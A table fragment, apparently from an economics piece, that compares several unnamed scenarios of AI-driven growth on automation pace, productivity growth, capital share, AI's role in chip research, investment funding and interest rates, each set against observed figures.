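| Time for machines to take over half of people's remaining tasks | No particular change | About 41 years | Keeps getting shorter | No general change up to 2023 |
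| Growth of output per hour | No increase | About 2% a year | Rises from decade to decade | 2.2% a year since 2019, 2.1% in the past year |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Rises only if profits there do | Roughly flat | Rises towards 100% | Flat or slightly falling |
| AI's share of the work in chip research | No particular change | Rises slowly | Approaches 20%, or less if AI also does other work | No reliable figure |
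| Source of money for AI investment | Profits from market power | Ordinary profits and borrowing | Increasingly, revenue from AI itself | Outside investors still important |
| Long-term real interest rates | Little change | Little change | Several points higher, if investors are confident of it | Somewhat high |
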